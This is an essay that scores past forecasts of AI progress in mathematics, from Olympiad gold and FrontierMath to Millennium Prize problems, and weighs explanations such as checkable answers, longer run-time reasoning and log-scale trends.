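The market used play money and had just opened, so its price reflected the opinions of very few people. The commenter who said 30% called it an intuition. Another commenter thought that most people who worked in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual opinion.

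Some people argued for a higher probability based on an approach that AI didn't end up taking. A former jury member of a similar contest pointed out that a program could solve most Olympiad geometry problems by converting them to algebra and solving the equations, and that a lucky selection of problems might be enough for gold. Christiano had the same worry, since Yudkowsky got four chances. But OpenAI reached gold with a language model, and Wei said the company had not used narrow methods designed for the task. Somebody who had assigned 40% because of geometry solvers would have scored well despite having a poor explanation.

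*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, written after GPT-4 came out, describes its author's wager with Michael Vassar, who had asked by email how to get people to change their minds when someone wins such a bet.

### FrontierMath, with and without a head start

FrontierMath's problems are much harder than those on MATH, but each still has a known answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. However, some participants had an advantage because they answered after o3's jump to 24%.

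Members of the expert panel did worse with more information. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI passed the first figure a year early and had nearly reached the second by September 2026, when the best score was 94%. Todd's forecast was still higher than most. According to AIgazine, 23% of the panel's experts thought AI would solve the benchmark by 2030. (That is a share of people and not a probability, so it has no surprisal.)

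People betting on another play-money market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, came much closer. In July 2025 they gave a 16% chance that AI would first reach that score in 2025, 41% in 2026 and 26% in 2027. The correct answer was 2026, the year they had considered most likely, for a surprisal of 1.3 bits. Like the AI Digest participants, these bettors had chosen to spend time on AI forecasting questions, and such people may simply expect faster progress than a panel that organisers recruit for its expertise.

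FrontierMath also has a fourth tier of research-level problems. On 12 September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem in this tier that no AI had solved. A problem counts as solved after a single success by any system, so there may be no one model that can solve them all.

### A Millennium problem by 2054

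In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI did it 21 months after the survey.

A median alone isn't enough to calculate a surprisal. But if a researcher with that median had thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year until it happened, they would have given it about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026, which is a surprisal of 4.6 bits. Researchers who expected progress to speed up later would have given it an even lower chance.

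Todd forecast a 7% chance by the end of 2027, a surprisal of 3.8 bits, and calls that forecast "woefully off". The expert panel considered a less demanding outcome, that AI would either solve such a problem or substantially help to solve it. AIgazine reports that the panel gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, the most optimistic quarter of the experts said 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

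AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so the panel's forecast of 20% by the end of 2030 has a surprisal of 2.3 bits. That understates how wrong the experts were about timing, because the solution came well before 2030. If they thought the chance was the same every year, their forecast implies only about a 9% chance by the end of 2027, which is close to Todd's 7%.

Todd attributes the miss partly to not expecting FrontierMath scores to rise so quickly, and partly to expecting a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. A forecaster who expected that gap could have predicted FrontierMath scores perfectly and still missed Navier–Stokes. Epoch AI has since built a benchmark, described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, of 68 significant Erdős problems that mathematicians had not solved by August 2026. A rising score on it would directly measure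 progress on open problems.

According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the advance. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was much closer to the truth than Marcus, but Todd quotes no probability from either of them, so we can't compute a surprisal or compare Schmidt with the panel. Todd also picked out Schmidt's forecast after the event. Many technology executives make bold predictions about AI, and we would need to see Schmidt's other predictions from the same period to learn whether he has unusual foresight.

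People at OpenAI seem to have been surprised too. Noam Brown, a researcher there, said in a September interview (Patel, *Noam Brown*, 2026) that they never wanted to underestimate the AI again.

### Answers that a computer can check

People now have several explanations for why AI advanced so fast in mathematics. Patel's main one is that the answers are easy to check. A developer can have a model attempt a huge number of problems and reward it whenever it is right, without paying a person to judge each attempt.

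None of the forecasts above used this idea to put a date on progress in mathematics. The closest example is from machine learning. By the end of 2024, some participants in the AI Digest survey had predicted high scores on the machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, partly because those tasks give fast feedback. Epoch AI says that people who argued this way tended to forecast 1.2 or more, and the result was slightly lower, at 1.13.

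Proofs were also just as easy to check in 2022. Christiano wrote his post about the bet in response to OpenAI's work on formal proofs, which computers verify, yet he gave AI only an 8% chance of gold. Checkable answers may well explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in a field like history, but to explain why this happened in 2025 and 2026 instead of ten years later, we also need to account for when developers learned to exploit them.

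If AI advanced quickly in mathematics because answers can be checked, it should be slower at the parts where nobody can mark an answer right or wrong, such as inventing a useful theory. Patel agrees that progress has favoured easily verified work such as finding counterexamples, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Their observations fit the explanation, but they were describing a pattern that had already appeared. Predicting now how much longer theory-building will take would be a better test.

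Patel also credits the models' persistence and their ability to connect ideas from many fields. About two years earlier, Patel had asked Dario Amodei why models that knew so much about many fields weren't combining that knowledge to make discoveries. The models' wide knowledge, which made their failure puzzling at the time, now helps explain their success. They had it both before and after the change, so a forecaster couldn't have used it to tell when the change would come.

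### More reasoning at run time

Models have also improved because developers let them reason longer before they answer. Wei cited this, along with reinforcement learning, when announcing OpenAI's Olympiad result.

Todd has a good claim to having predicted this. In March 2025, four months before the Olympiad, Todd published an article arguing that longer reasoning, bigger training runs, reinforcement learning, and software that lets models act as agents would all keep driving progress through 2028. The article made numerical forecasts for the end of 2026, and by Todd's count about three were on track and three or four were too low. The article also said that the leap after 2026 "might take us into beyond-human-level problem solving", which Todd thinks has arguably already happened in mathematics.

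A test by First Proof (2026) gives some idea of how much extra reasoning helps. In October 2026, it gave AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems without human help. Each problem had a known solution of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, which uses Astra as its base model but does far more computation, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much.

In First Proof's previous round, ProofCouncil spent $3,200 to solve seven problems. The problems were different, so the comparison is rough, but solving seven for $36 suggests that better models contributed more to the recent progress than bigger run-time budgets did. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because a better model may have learned to reason for longer.

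### Steady progress on a logarithmic scale

Todd also offers the explanation that every doubling of a score is an equal step on a logarithmic scale. This is similar to the smooth curves that Yudkowsky said people would always find afterwards. Todd had underrated small early gains, and says that correcting this by the end of 2025 led to better forecasts.

But the FrontierMath record doesn't look steady on this scale. OpenAI's o3 raised it from 2% to 24%, or 3.6 doublings, in a single step at the end of 2024. It rose by another 0.8 of a doubling in all of 2025, and by 1.2 doublings in the first nine months of 2026.

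A logarithmic scale also stops making sense near 100%, where a score can't double again, so a forecaster would probably have used an S-shaped curve. A forecast made this way at the start of 2026 for the September score would depend heavily on where the curve starts, because the record had two values in the last weeks of 2024.

| Score used for the end of 2024 | Score at the end of 2025 | Forecast for September 2026 |
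|---|---|---|
| 24% (after o3) | 40.7% | 55% |
| 2% (before o3) | 40.7% | 91% |

The actual score was 94%. In January 2026, the first curve would have looked at least as sensible as the second, since it starts from the better and more recent score. Now that we know the result, it is easy to choose the second curve and say that the result was on trend.

Anyone who cites the rise on FrontierMath as evidence for S-curves should also count SWE-bench Verified, where some AI Digest forecasters used the same argument and guessed too high.

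### Patel's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. An important reason for the change was seeing how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI is good at. Researchers try many ideas, measure whether training gets more efficient, and keep what works, so they don't need a model that can found a new field. If that is right, AI's progress in mathematics is an early sign of how it will progress in AI research.

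The argument relies partly on hindsight. To show that AI research contains plenty of discoveries that someone persistent could make, Patel cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who believes that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier. Many of the ideas were available by then, but Douglas already knows which of them to combine, while researchers at the time also had plenty of ideas that led nowhere.

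Patel's essay also makes progress look faster than it was. Patel writes that models could "barely solve any problems" from a high-school contest in 2024 and won Olympiad gold in 2025. But an AI had already reached the silver-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2024, though it was a specialised system and not an ordinary chatbot.

Christiano's change of mind is easier to evaluate than Patel's, because Christiano wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his views. Patel had no such record for mathematics, so we can't tell whether Patel's views changed too much or too little. But Patel has now made a dated prediction about AI research that others will be able to check.

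### What people could have known, and when

Forecasters foresaw the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 and, with less confidence, the jump past 80% in 2026. The July 2025 prediction market gave that jump a 57% chance of happening by the end of 2026. The expert panel could have seen the same market and scores.

The Olympiad gold medal was foreseeable by July 2024, when AI had reached silver and needed only one more year of progress. It was much less clear in early 2022. Christiano was right that forecasters had almost no trend to use, and anything from his 8% to the market's 40% seems defensible given what people knew then. The superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to defend, because giving such a low probability requires knowing a lot about what AI won't be able to do in three years.

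The solution of a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 looks foreseeable mostly in hindsight. No probability recorded before 2026 for AI solving one by 2030 was above 20%, even when helping a human counted. Nobody had shown how FrontierMath scores translate into success on open problems, so even a perfect forecast of those scores would not have predicted when AI would solve one. The evidence improved during 2026, when AI began to solve Erdős problems. But Patel recalls that many people discounted those successes because perhaps no human had seriously tried the problems or a similar solution had already been published.

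By late October, outsiders had much better reasons to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because AI had solved one Millennium problem and proved a weaker form of the hypothesis. But a weaker form can be far easier to prove than the full statement, and none of the forecasts above was specifically about the Riemann hypothesis. By then Alpöge had been working on it with Claude for months, so a few people at Anthropic could have given a far better forecast than anyone outside.
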